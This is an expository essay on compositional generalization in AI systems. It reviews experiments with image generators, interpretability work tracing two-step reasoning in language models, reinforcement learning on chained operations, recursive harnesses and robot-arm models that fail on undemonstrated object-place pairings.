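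Image models no longer have much trouble drawing a horse riding an astronaut. In April 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted a picture by OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. The model also added an unrequested road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". A horse riding an astronaut had been a well-known test for years, so the training data may have included that pair, but it is much less likely to have included the whole stack.

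### Why a new combination appears suddenly

Researchers have to train their own models to know exactly which combinations are new. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues did this in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), using small diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. Each image showed one circle or triangle that was red or blue and large or small, making eight combinations. The models received a three-digit code instead of a caption, so they could not fail by misreading English.

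The training images covered the large red circle and the three combinations that differ from it in one feature. Three of the four held-out combinations differed from a training combination in only one feature. The fourth, the small blue triangle, differed from every training combination in at least two.

The model learned the combinations in order of their distance from the training data. It could draw blue shapes that differed from the training examples by one feature after about 20 epochs (passes through the training data), but the small blue triangle only after about 40. The fragment reading predicts this order, but not that the model would eventually draw the most distant combination. Even that success doesn't require much structure, because these features don't interact, and Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel models can handle such tasks by addition.

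The ability to draw the small blue triangle appeared suddenly because it depended on three abilities at once. Okawa and colleagues trained classifiers to estimate the probability that a picture had the right shape, the right size and the right colour, and multiplied the three. Most of the training images were red, so colour came last. Suppose the model gets the shape right 95% of the time and the size right 95% of the time, but the colour only 10% of the time. Its score is:

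0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.09

If the colour then improves to 90%, the score becomes:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.81

The score jumps from 9% to 81%, while the average of the three abilities rises only from 67% to 93%. In the experiment, too, a score based on addition rose smoothly. Part of the sudden jump therefore comes from the scoring method, but a picture that is only partly right, such as a red triangle instead of a blue one, is still no use to the person who asked for it.

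Okawa and colleagues also give a formula for how long such learning takes. If a combination requires n separate abilities, and the model has a probability p of acquiring each one at every step, the chance that it has all of them after t steps is:

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With p = 0.1, the chance passes 50% after 7 steps for one ability, 12 for two, 18 for four and 24 for eight. Doubling the number of abilities adds only five or six steps, so on this account, complex combinations should follow soon after simple ones. Vegner and colleagues instead interpret the experiment as showing that training time grows exponentially with distance. The figures of 20 and 40 epochs aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

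In another version of the experiment, the only small shape in training was a triangle. When the researchers requested small circles, the model drew small triangles. The fragment reading predicts this return to a familiar combination, which also happens with robots. The test was not entirely fair, because the training data was consistent with the code for "small" meaning "small triangle". But the error was hard to correct. Further training on large blue triangles didn't help, and adding small circles to the training data made the model forget combinations it had already learned.

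### Able to draw it, but not on request

A model may be able to draw a combination before any ordinary prompt can make it do so. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then tested them on small blue circles. Early in training, the models drew one of the familiar combinations instead. When size made the bigger visible difference in the training images, the circles came out small but red, and when colour did, they came out blue but large.

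In some of five training runs, the model could draw small blue circles on request after about 8,000 steps, but in others it never learned to. The researchers then tried to force the result, either by adding the component for "blue" directly to the model's internal activity or by exaggerating the colour in the prompt beyond anything in training. Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps on.

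The same interventions failed before about 6,000 steps, so their later success can't be explained only by the researchers supplying the missing blue. The model must have learned something by then that the researchers could use. Park and colleagues also took the part that processes the prompt from a fully trained model and put it into earlier versions of the same model. These versions could draw small blue circles from an ordinary prompt, starting at about the same point in training as the other methods began to work. After that point, the model mostly had to learn how to connect the prompt to an ability it already had. Wang and colleagues' robot had a similar problem with the movements it had learned.

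In an experiment with photographs of faces, the researchers excluded women with hats from the training data. After 2 million training steps, the model still drew women without hats when the prompt asked for hats, but it drew the hats when the researchers intervened on its internal activity.

Incomplete captions make the problem worse. People rarely write "red strawberry", since strawberries are usually red, and one image generator drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. Park and colleagues imitated this by deleting the word "red" from some captions of red triangles. The more often they deleted it, the more the model's attempts at blue triangles shifted to purple and finally to red. When half of the captions lacked the word, three of five models still failed to draw blue triangles after 2,000 steps. All five succeeded after about 1,000 steps when the prompt exaggerated the colour.

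A failed prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model can't produce a combination. But these experiments provide little evidence about binding, because each shape picture contains only one object, so a colour can't end up on the wrong one. Vegner and colleagues add that tests of this kind require only weak systematicity, since colour always fills a shape's interior and never, for example, its outline. Drawing a horse as the rider is a harder test, because it puts the horse in an unfamiliar role.

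### Up to seven added concepts

*ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applied the method of Skill-Mix to pictures. Each prompt starts with one object and adds k concepts, drawn at random from eight categories such as colour, number, texture and position. GPT-4o writes the prompt and later answers a yes-or-no question about each concept in the picture. The picture passes only if every answer is yes. DALL-E 3, the best of the eight models tested in 2024, passed 83% of the time with one added concept and 8% with seven.

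Wu and colleagues trace the decline to training data. They examined 882 captions from LAION, a large public collection of captioned images, and found that each had 2.75 categories on average and never more than six. Colour appeared in 476 captions, but shape in only 24 and position in 20. The fragment reading predicts trouble with combinations this rare in training, but errors on single concepts would also lower the score as prompts get longer.

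Later scores make it possible to separate these effects. Wi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Correlation-Weighted Multi-Reward Optimization for Compositional Generation*, report how often models drew each concept correctly and how often they drew all of them. The product rule predicts the second number from the first. With seven added concepts, and so eight in total, it does well:

| Model | Single concepts right | Product rule (eighth power) | All eight right |
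|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 79.4% | 15.8% | 17.5% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 65.8% | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 50.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The rule fitted Vasileva's text constraints much less well.

Multiplication explains only part of the drop, because models also draw each concept less reliably when a prompt has more of them. Qwen-Image drew 90.5% of concepts correctly when a prompt had two. At that rate, it would have drawn all eight concepts correctly 45% of the time, not 17.5%. Wi and colleagues found that concepts compete. When a model drew the same prompt ten times, the pictures that got one concept right often got another wrong, and more pairs of concepts conflicted as prompts grew longer. Training that gave extra weight to the conflicting concepts raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 3.7% to 18.8%. The structured reading can explain this competition only by adding some further limit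 on the model's capacity.

The best scores come from systems that correct their own pictures, much as Alexander had guessed. In Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues' *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (2026), a second model compares each picture with the prompt and writes instructions for an image editor to fix it. With seven added concepts, Qwen-Image reached 66.5% using up to 16 rounds of drawing or editing per prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 reached 61.9% using up to 12 rounds. DALL-E 3's 8% in 2024 came from a single attempt at each prompt, so it is not directly comparable. Newer generators such as ChatGPT Images 2.0 may well score higher.

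Repeated attempts without correction helped less. When Qwen-Image drew 16 separate pictures and the second model picked the best, the score was 49.6%. If each picture had an independent 17.5% chance of being right, about 95% of prompts would have had at least one correct picture among the 16. Some of the gap may arise because the second model sometimes picks the wrong picture and the two studies used different graders, but Qwen-Image probably also fails repeatedly on the same prompts.

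Correction also brings these systems closer to pursuing a stated goal. A generator that draws once can't respond to its mistakes, whereas the combined system keeps changing the picture until it matches the prompt or the attempts run out. But it is the second model, which the researchers added, that compares the picture with the prompt. The higher score is evidence about the whole system and doesn't show that the generator itself represents the scene it is supposed to draw.

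## Chained questions and what happens inside the network

A language model that answers a question straight away leaves no drafts to inspect, unlike a system that redraws a picture until it matches the prompt. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas and the model replies "Austin", it may have first identified the state as Texas and then found the capital of Texas. Or it may have linked Dallas directly to Austin, since the two names often occur together in text. The structured reading requires parts that also work for other questions. The steps through Texas meet that requirement, but the direct link is a fragment that works only for this question.

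Instructions can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the kettle in the warehouse goes to bay 2, and the staff often tell the robot to take the mug to wherever the kettle goes. A robot that looks up the kettle's bay and a robot that has linked the whole sentence to bay 2 will both take the mug to the right place, so nobody can tell them apart by watching them. If the staff then move the kettle to bay 4, only the robot that looks up the bay will still succeed, because the other will keep taking the mug to bay 2.

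### Looking for Texas

A transformer keeps a vector for each word of its input and updates it at each layer. After the last layer, it converts the final vector into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the next word. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion to vectors from earlier layers. If "Texas" scores highly in the middle layers and "Austin" only later, the model probably worked out the state as a step toward finding the capital.

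To test whether the model uses this information, researchers change its internal state and see whether the answer changes accordingly. If Texas is an intermediate step in reaching Austin, replacing the representation of Texas with that of California should change the answer to Sacramento.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the network out of 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. Then they traced which features influenced which others when the model completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is".

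The resulting map has two branches. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. In the other, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The branches meet in features that promote the word "Austin".

The map describes a copy of Claude and may be wrong about Claude itself, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. Finally, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar sentence about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

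The swap is strong evidence of a reusable part, because the step that finds a capital also worked on a state the sentence never mentioned. For places that aren't US states, the researchers had to activate the features more strongly to change the answer. They also found that the model used a direct shortcut to Austin alongside the route through Texas, so even in this example it didn't rely on a single method.

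Many texts mention Dallas, Texas and Austin together, so the experiment shows how Claude handles a familiar combination, but not whether it can handle a new one. The researchers also selected this example from their successes, and their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it remains unclear how often models take the longer route.

### Correct answers by both routes

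*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) compared the two routes across 18 tasks. Each task chains two steps, such as finding a word's opposite and then translating it into Spanish (bogus, authentic, auténtico), or finding a film's director and then the director's birth year. The models saw ten example inputs with their final answers, then a new input.

Models that could do both steps often failed at the whole task. When Llama 3 3B, a small open model, could do each step separately, it still got the combination wrong between 20% and 100% of the time, depending on the task. This failure rate is called the compositionality gap. On four representative tasks, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, but the last increase in size, from 70 to 405 billion parameters, didn't reduce it further. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons in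 writing before it answers, had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o.

Part of the gap comes from having to infer the rule, not from combining steps. The examples never stated the task, so a model shown 922 turning into 2,044 had to work out the rule as well as apply it. When the prompt included an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as models grew, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to eliminating it. All these models date from 2024 and 2025.

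Khandelwal and Pavlick then used the logit lens on Llama 3 3B, on questions where the model got both steps and the combination right. In the Spanish task, the English opposite showed up clearly before the Spanish word. In the film task, the birth year appeared without any detectable sign of the director. Results could differ even between tasks of the same form. When the model had to add a number and double the sum, signs of the sum, the middle term, depended on whether the number added was 10 or 100. On 82% of questions, the middle term was either clearly visible or almost entirely absent. Tasks where it was visible were only slightly more likely to have high accuracy.

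The arrangement of the model's vectors for inputs and answers best predicted the route. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Dallas is (1, 4) and Austin (3, 5), while Oakland is (2, 7) and Sacramento (4, 8). Adding (2, 1) to either city gives the right capital without using Texas or California. The better a single shift of this kind fitted a task, the weaker the trace of the middle term. Across the 12 tasks with enough correct answers to analyse, the fit accounted for about 65% of the variation in that trace, and results were similar in four other models. The figure fell to 30% with a different method of reading out the middle term, which makes the relationship less certain.

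A middle term that the lens can't read might still exist in some other form. To check, Khandelwal and Pavlick had the model give the German opposite of one word, copied the internal state where that opposite was most visible, and inserted it while the model was finding the Spanish opposite of another word. The original answer nearly vanished, and the Spanish word for the inserted opposite became more likely. The German word for it also became more likely, so the inserted state contained more than the middle term, and the result is less clean than the swap of Texas for California. These insertions had less effect where the lens had found no middle term, which supports the idea of a separate direct route.

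Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that models treat whatever training has represented well as a single unit, and combine steps only for the rest. If so, neither reading is true of the whole model, and new combinations are where it should need to combine steps. The two researchers did not test whether models generalize better on questions they answer this way, which would be the obvious next experiment. The middle term was also visible in many wrong answers, so computing it doesn't guarantee that the model will use it correctly.

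### Multiplication as a graph of steps

Long multiplication can involve dozens of intermediate results, compared with one in a two-step question. To multiply 7 by 49, a pupil works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then works out 7 × 4 = 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and writes 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represents such calculations as graphs, where each partial result is a point with arrows to the results that depend on it.

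At the time, ChatGPT and GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 55% and 59% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It solved almost all new problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out the steps did not help with larger problems. Neither did continuing the training long after its scores had levelled off, which cost $50,000 for one version.

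Failure on longer problems doesn't by itself favour the fragment reading. A system that applied the right rules but slipped on 1% of steps would complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Dziri and colleagues prove a general version of this result and argue that transformers may be inherently limited. But their proofs apply to anything that makes errors at a steady rate and rarely recovers from them, including a person who understands the rules.

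Their better evidence comes from comparing the problems the models got right with those they got wrong. For each partial result, the researchers counted how often the portion of the graph leading up to it occurred in training. These portions were significantly more common in training for the problems the models answered correctly. The fragment reading predicts this pattern, since a model that applied general rules should handle rare partial calculations as well as common ones. However, the common ones may also be easier, and the researchers could not look inside the models to check what produced the answers.

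The models sometimes reached the correct answer without relying on the steps they wrote. When multiplying a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size missing from training, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one wrong step. A pupil who wrote a wrong step would usually get a wrong answer, so these models must have had some more direct way to reach the product, much as Llama 3 3B reached birth years without finding directors.

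### Practice at combining

Dziri and colleagues trained their models to reproduce answers or worked solutions. Later experiments suggest that the kind of training matters a great deal. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented 25 operations on strings, such as removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names like "func_16". They taught Llama 3.1 8B what each operation does, and from then on showed it only the names. They then trained it on pairs of some of the operations, such as func_2(func_16(x)), and tested it on combinations of the others.

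| Further training | Chains of two | Chains of three |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single operations | under 25% | near 0% |
| Imitating correct solutions to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning worked only when the practice included combinations of operations. After that training, the model also solved about 15% of chains of four operations, although it had never practised more than two at a time.

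The errors changed as well. On chains of three, most failures had come from ignoring the chain or misreading the order of the operations. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model never ignored the chain, and the most common error was a mistake in a single operation. The structured reading predicts errors of this kind. It fits the scores less well, because a model that got each operation right 90% of the time should get 73% of chains of three right (0.9³). Longer chains may produce longer, harder strings, which would explain some of the shortfall.

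The ability to combine string operations even carried over to arithmetic. In the Countdown task, a model has to reach a target number by combining given numbers. A model that knew the basics of both tasks solved 17% of three-number Countdown problems. That rose to 35% after practice combining string operations, but only to about 20% after practice with single ones. Stored fragments of string problems can't explain the larger gain, since they contain no arithmetic.

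With SCAN, reinforcement learning seemed mainly to make a model choose answers it could already produce occasionally. Yuan and colleagues tested for this by allowing many attempts. On chains of five operations, the model trained on combinations led by about 4 percentage points with one attempt and about 25 with 1,024. If reinforcement learning had only made the model favor answers it could already produce, its lead should have shrunk with more attempts.

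Kong and colleagues' proof concerned models trained on one standard solution per problem. They also ran experiments with similar string operations, taking a model that had learned from worked examples that chained three operations and training it further with reinforcement learning. On new chains of four, its accuracy rose from 4.8% to 14.8% after practice with single operations, and to 42.6% after the same amount of practice with chains of three.

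They also removed 8 of the 24 operations from the reinforcement learning, and accuracy fell on chains that used those operations. Training on the missing operations individually did little for deeper chains, but training on them inside chains restored much of the lost accuracy. Models evidently need to learn how an operation connects to others, which practising it alone doesn't teach. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result in mathematics, where models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. Transfer worked better in the other direction in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), where practice on combined tasks also improved the individual skills.

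Even the best training left the model better at chains of operations it had seen than at new ones. In one experiment by Kong and colleagues, the model solved 98% of problems whose chain of three operations had occurred in training, but only 55% of those with a new chain of the same length. The structured reading predicts no such difference. Before reinforcement learning, the scores were 83% and 22%, so the gap had narrowed.

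Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if its earlier training included no combinations. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended chains of two skills to chains of three to five when the earlier training included some chains of two, but achieved nothing when it covered only single skills. *Select and Improve* notes that this conflicts with the results of Yuan and colleagues. One likely reason is that the reward can only strengthen what a model already does sometimes. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve, whereas *Select and Improve* began with chains of at least three. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) fits this explanation. On chains of four, a model trained with reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3%, but one that had first learned from combined examples started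 at about 40% and reached about 50%.

The effect extends from strings to mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. Models that practised on pairs did better on triples than models that practised on the original problems, with the smallest rising from 40% to 69% and the largest from 58% to 78%.

The arrangement of the steps matters as well as their number. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) sorted solutions to Countdown by shape. Models learned balanced expressions, such as (3 + 5) × (9 − 2), before deep, lopsided ones. They also solved problems with shapes absent from training, but stayed unreliable when the nesting was on the right, as in 3 + (5 × (9 − 2)). A system with a general rule for nesting would have no obvious reason to do worse on one side, though a model that writes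 from left to right has to start a right-nested expression before it has worked out the nested part.

### Scale, coverage and readable parts

*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) trained plain networks from scratch on artificial tasks to control which combinations were new. Each task mixed a few modules from a larger set, for example three out of 16, and the network received a description of the mixture along with an input. Each module was a grid of numbers, and the task added its grids before a nonlinear step. The modules therefore interacted, unlike the parts of the additive tasks that Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel models can handle.

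Larger networks and more training tasks both improved performance on new mixtures, and the number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible ones. Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can approximate the whole family of tasks with a number of units that grows in proportion to the number of modules, while memorizing every mixture would take exponentially more. In these experiments, scale favoured the general solution, though it could have made memorizing easier.

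This worked only when every module appeared in the training tasks and no group of modules appeared only with one another. The warehouse demonstrations break the second condition because each item has its own bay. A bigger network would therefore not have helped that robot.

When networks succeeded on new mixtures, the researchers could read the modules from the networks' internal activity with a simple linear formula. The most informative result came when the network received examples of a task instead of a description. The same kind of formula recovered nothing useful from the examples themselves, but it recovered the modules almost completely from the network's activity (R² = 0.90, where 1 is perfect), so the network had inferred the modules from the examples. This is a step towards showing representational systematicity, but the researchers did not swap one module for another inside the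 network to test whether the answer depended on it, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the parts they studied.

Redhardt and colleagues found the same pattern in a small grid world, where the modules were preferences and the network had to choose the best action for a new mixture of them. This result bears more directly on goals than the results about state capitals do. It shows that a network can represent the parts of a new goal and act accordingly, at least when it receives the goal as an input and the world resembles the one in training.

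### A program that splits the task

Another approach leaves much of the combining to ordinary software. A harness is the program around a language model that decides what text the model receives and what happens to its output. In most harnesses, the model rereads its whole history at every step, which gets longer and stranger as the task goes on. A Recursive Language Model instead keeps the long text in a file. The main model sees only small parts of it and writes code that splits it up, sends the pieces to fresh copies of a model and combines the replies.

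In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family in this harness. They used reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks, then tested the model on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In one task, the model gets a long list of questions and must answer queries about the kinds of question in it, which requires reading and labelling each one. The harness could label short batches in training and label more batches in the test.

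The model with a harness had scores on long tasks that closely followed its scores on short ones. Without the harness, the same model often learned the short tasks better but improved less on the long ones. The model with the harness also transferred strategies between subjects. For example, after practice at finding documents with similar writing styles, it got better at finding analogous mathematics problems.

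Zhang and colleagues explain this by saying that every call to the model stays "locally in-distribution", meaning that the model receives input of a kind it can already handle, even though the whole task is new. As evidence, they report that the code written for long tasks closely resembled successful code from training, and that the copies labelled pieces about as accurately in long tasks as in training. This is close to the fragment reading of each call, since the main model repeats a familiar plan and the copies answer familiar questions. Yet the system as a whole succeeds far from its training examples, as the structured reading would predict.

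However, the plan has to suit the task. On eight harder tasks that didn't share a method with the training tasks, the same training raised a stronger Qwen model's average score only from 46.1 to 48.5, and lowered its scores on some tasks. A version called RLM-27B reached 58.5, but it had learned from artificial exercises that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed after studying separate examples of those tasks. Claude had therefore already done much of the work of finding a suitable plan.

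In another experiment, the researchers took 87 tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time and joined them in random sequences of four, with each correct answer unlocking the next task. If the model had remained as reliable on each task, it would have completed about 90% of the sequences (0.975⁴). It completed only 55.2%, because the accumulated history of earlier tasks interfered with its work on later ones. When the researchers trained it to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of the whole harness, the figure rose to 77.5%. Suggesting this method in the prompt, instead of training the model to use it, lowered the figure to 47.2%.

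### Model or system?

Someone who multiplies on paper still understands multiplication, although the paper holds the partial results. One might say the same of a model with a harness, since the model writes the code that splits the task. But the code also supplies part of the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks lacked. A variable in a program holds whatever the program puts into it, and a loop treats the thousandth piece exactly like the first. The harness has these properties by default, as symbolic systems do, so the network doesn't have to learn them.

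We can't credit the scores to the model or the harness alone. On the eight harder tasks, before any further training, the harness raised the stronger model's average from 30.5 to 46.1 but lowered a weaker model's from 22.6 to 15.3. The whole system is therefore the right thing to test when the question is whether an instruction will be carried out.

If anything in the system represents the user's request as a whole, it is the main model. A copy that labels one question neither has nor needs information about what the user wanted to know about the whole list. In some of the artificial exercises, the copies were fakes that returned prepared answers, and the main model still learned to direct them. Researchers could look for a representation of the whole request in the main model, using the same swaps that changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. Zhang and colleagues studied how the system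 divides up text, not what happens inside the network.

The main model's plan also determines which outcome the system works towards, and the plan can be wrong even if every call succeeds. With another harness, called Pi, the model sometimes learned to have its copies read fixed portions of the data. Those portions can cover everything that matters in a short text, but given a long one, a system that does this would competently answer a question about part of the text when the user had asked about all of it.

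## Robot arms told to carry out an undemonstrated combination

A robot arm's mistake is visible because the physical result doesn't match the one stated in the instruction, whereas a user who gets a competent answer about part of a text may never notice that the system answered the wrong question.

A vision-language-action model uses camera images and a written instruction to produce a robot's next movements. Developers usually start from a model that already connects pictures with text, attach a smaller network that outputs movements, and train the combined model on recorded demonstrations.

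### Four cubes and four plates

Yang and colleagues put a cube and a plate in each of four colours on a simulated table. Each instruction names one cube and one plate, so there are 16 possible pairings, but the demonstrations covered only the four in which the colours match. In those demonstrations, as in the warehouse, each item has its own destination.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on 50 demonstrations of each matching pair. With standard fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole model, all three scored about 99% or better on the demonstrated pairings. On the 12 undemonstrated pairings, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 scored 8.4% and its π0 scored 2.8%, while Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 scored 1.1%. Changing less of the pretrained model helped only π0.5, which reached 21.1% or 46.3% depending on the method. On a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with demonstrated pairings and 9 of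 60 with new ones.

In one of the real trials, the arm was told to put the blue cube on the green plate. It picked up the blue cube but put it on the blue plate. The fragment reading predicts this kind of reversion to a familiar combination, but one trial isn't enough to tell how common it is.

Yang and colleagues counted such outcomes in another simulated scene, using publicly released models trained on ten tasks there. They asked for five new pairings of familiar objects and places, such as putting the wine bottle on the stove. The table shows what the arms did (π0-FAST is a variant of π0).

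| Model | Did as told | Familiar task with the same object | Familiar task with the same place | Other familiar task | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 50.9% | 38.4% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| π0-FAST | 19.5% | 41.9% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 33.7% |
| π0 | 2.9% | 9.6% | 48.8% | 0.5% | 38.1% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 2.0% | 39.3% | 25.5% | 1.9% | 31.3% |

In 58% to 84% of failures, depending on the model, the arm completed a task from training instead. Nearly all of those tasks shared an object or a place with the instruction. π0.5 usually moved the right object to the wrong place, while π0 usually moved the wrong object to the right place.

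### The vision shortcut

Yang and colleagues suspect a vision shortcut, in which the model relies on the picture instead of the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) describes a model trained without any instructions that still succeeded on 44.6% of trials across 24 tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the picture was usually enough to identify the task.

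Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, show why training does little to discourage the shortcut. Write H for uncertainty, measured in bits, and a vertical bar for "given". Then:

H(movement | picture) − H(movement | picture, instruction) ≤ H(instruction | picture)

The instruction can't help the model predict the demonstrated movement by more than the uncertainty that remains about the instruction once the model has seen the picture.

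At the start of a demonstration with the cubes, any of the four matching pairs could come next, so the picture leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. Once the gripper holds the blue cube, only one demonstrated instruction fits. No uncertainty remains, so reading the instruction can't improve the model's predictions from then on. This would explain why the arm followed the first half of the instruction but not the second.

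The inequality shows that a model can ignore the instruction without doing worse in training, but not that it will. Vision alone can't explain the results with the wine bottle. All ten familiar tasks began in the same scene, so an arm that ignored its instruction would not be expected to favour tasks that shared a word with it. A model can also use the instruction's words, but badly. Two π0.5 trials with an empty instruction also produced familiar tasks (turning on the stove and putting the bowl on the plate), but no training example had shown the model that an arm without instructions should stay still.

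In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) argue that the instruction selects a familiar task, and vision then guides the arm through it. They changed the instruction or the scene in 381 trials with π0.5. The arm followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of trials, did what the change required or came close in 27%, and moved incoherently in 4%.

When researchers moved the target object by 10 cm, the arm usually followed it. When they swapped two objects, the arm often went to the object now in the target's usual place. In nine trials they both swapped and shifted the objects, and every time the arm tracked the wrong object to its new position. The imaginary arm that tied the word "blue" to the left-hand bowl would make the same mistake. The real arm adjusted to the shift, so it was doing more than replaying a recorded movement.

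Chen and colleagues also replaced the internal state that guides the arm's movements with the state from another task, leaving the real scene and instruction unchanged. In 109 of 200 trials, the arm ended up nearer the other task's object, which never happened without the replacement. It never completed the other task, perhaps because the replacement also cut off its live view of the scene. Under Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard, having a goal means that a state representing the goal helps cause the behaviour. This arm comes close to meeting that standard. But its goals seem to come from a list of demonstrated tasks, whereas following new instructions would require building a goal from an object and a place.

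### Borrowing a movement from another demonstration

Yang and colleagues' remedy, CRAFT, shows the model a familiar picture with a changed instruction. For example, the picture shows the arm carrying the blue cube, and the instruction is changed to "green plate". No demonstration shows the right movement from that position, so CRAFT borrows one.

A separate model marks where picking ends and placing begins in each demonstration, so every frame has a label for the skill in progress, such as "place on the green plate". The robot model condenses its input into two summaries. One represents what to do now, based on the picture and the instruction, and the other represents the state of the scene, based only on the picture. The network that produces movements receives only these summaries. Training also encourages the model to give interchangeable "what to do" summaries for different executions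 of the same skill.

CRAFT then takes the "what to do" summary for the blue cube and the changed instruction and combines it with the scene summary from another demonstration, in which the arm was placing the green cube on the green plate. It trains the model to reproduce the movement recorded in that demonstration. To succeed, the model has to summarize the changed instruction as "place on the green plate", even though the picture paired with that instruction shows a blue cube.

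If the plate in the instruction changes while the arm is still reaching for the blue cube, the right movement stays the same for now, so CRAFT keeps the original movement as the target. With π0.5, the success rate on new pairings was 84.2% when practice included both borrowed and unchanged movements, compared with 14.7% with only the borrowed ones and 0.4% with only the unchanged ones.

The next table gives success on undemonstrated combinations. The longer task adds pressing a button and uses two colours, with only the all-red and all-blue combinations demonstrated.

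| Model | Cube and plate, standard | Cube and plate, CRAFT | With button, standard | With button, CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8.4% | 84.2% | 0.7% | 62.6% |
| π0 | 2.8% | 64.3% | 0.3% | 40.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.1% | 72.1% | 1.1% | 31.9% |

On the real robot, success with new pairings rose from 9 of 60 trials to 43 of 60, and the score on demonstrated pairings stayed at 19 of 20. In simulation, the researchers chose the best saved version of each model using the same trials they reported. This inflates every method's score somewhat, but it can't explain gaps this large.

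A more serious limitation is that the changed instructions in training name the same 12 pairings as the test. The model never saw the arm put a blue cube on a green plate, but it did train on instructions naming that pairing. This resembles the treatment of "jump" in Lake and Baroni's shuffled episodes. A stricter test would leave some pairings out of the changed instructions too.

The remaining failures also follow a pattern that the structured reading doesn't predict. With the red cube and the green plate, π0.5 succeeded 90.7% of the time and GR00T only 30.7%. On the button task, GR00T succeeded mainly on two of the six new combinations (red cube, blue plate, blue button; and blue cube, red plate, red button). In both, the plate and the button are the same colour, as they always were in training. GR00T had learned to treat the plate's colour as independent of the cube's, but mostly not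 the button's colour as independent of the plate's.

### Had the arm already learned the parts?

CRAFT adds no new recordings of movements, so the original demonstrations and what the model already knew must together have contained enough information to carry out most of the new pairings. But CRAFT changes what a model learns during fine-tuning, so its success doesn't show that the standard models had learned the parts and merely failed to combine them.

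Better evidence comes from a method that leaves the fine-tuned model as it is. Yang and colleagues trained a second model without instructions, and at each step combined the two models' predictions:

prediction = without instruction + ω × (with instruction − without instruction)

Setting ω to 1 gives the original model, and larger values exaggerate the instruction's effect. For the version of π0.5 that had scored 46.3% on new pairings, setting ω to 5 raised the score to 66.5%. That model must have been able to carry out some pairings it normally got wrong, just as the image generators could draw a blue circle only when the prompt exaggerated the colour. But the best scores for π0 and GR00T were below 7%, so they showed little sign of a hidden ability.

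Another experiment suggests that the skills themselves were tied to the settings in which the models learned them. The researchers trained the models on picking and placing separately, then gave them one skill at a time. If each skill had worked in any setting, this should have nearly solved the task, but π0.5 succeeded on only 25.7% of new pairings and the other models on about 13%. Each cube had started beside its own plate in training, so "place on the green plate" had always involved moving a green cube a short distance. The longer movement may have been difficult for the arm, or seeing a blue cube may still have led it to the blue plate.

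After CRAFT, the skills were much easier to reuse. Replacing π0.5's "what to do" summary with one from another execution of the same skill changed the predicted movement by only 4% on average, while replacing it with a summary of a different skill changed it far more. This is good evidence of representational systematicity for these eight skills, though the designers had built in the place where the parts are represented.

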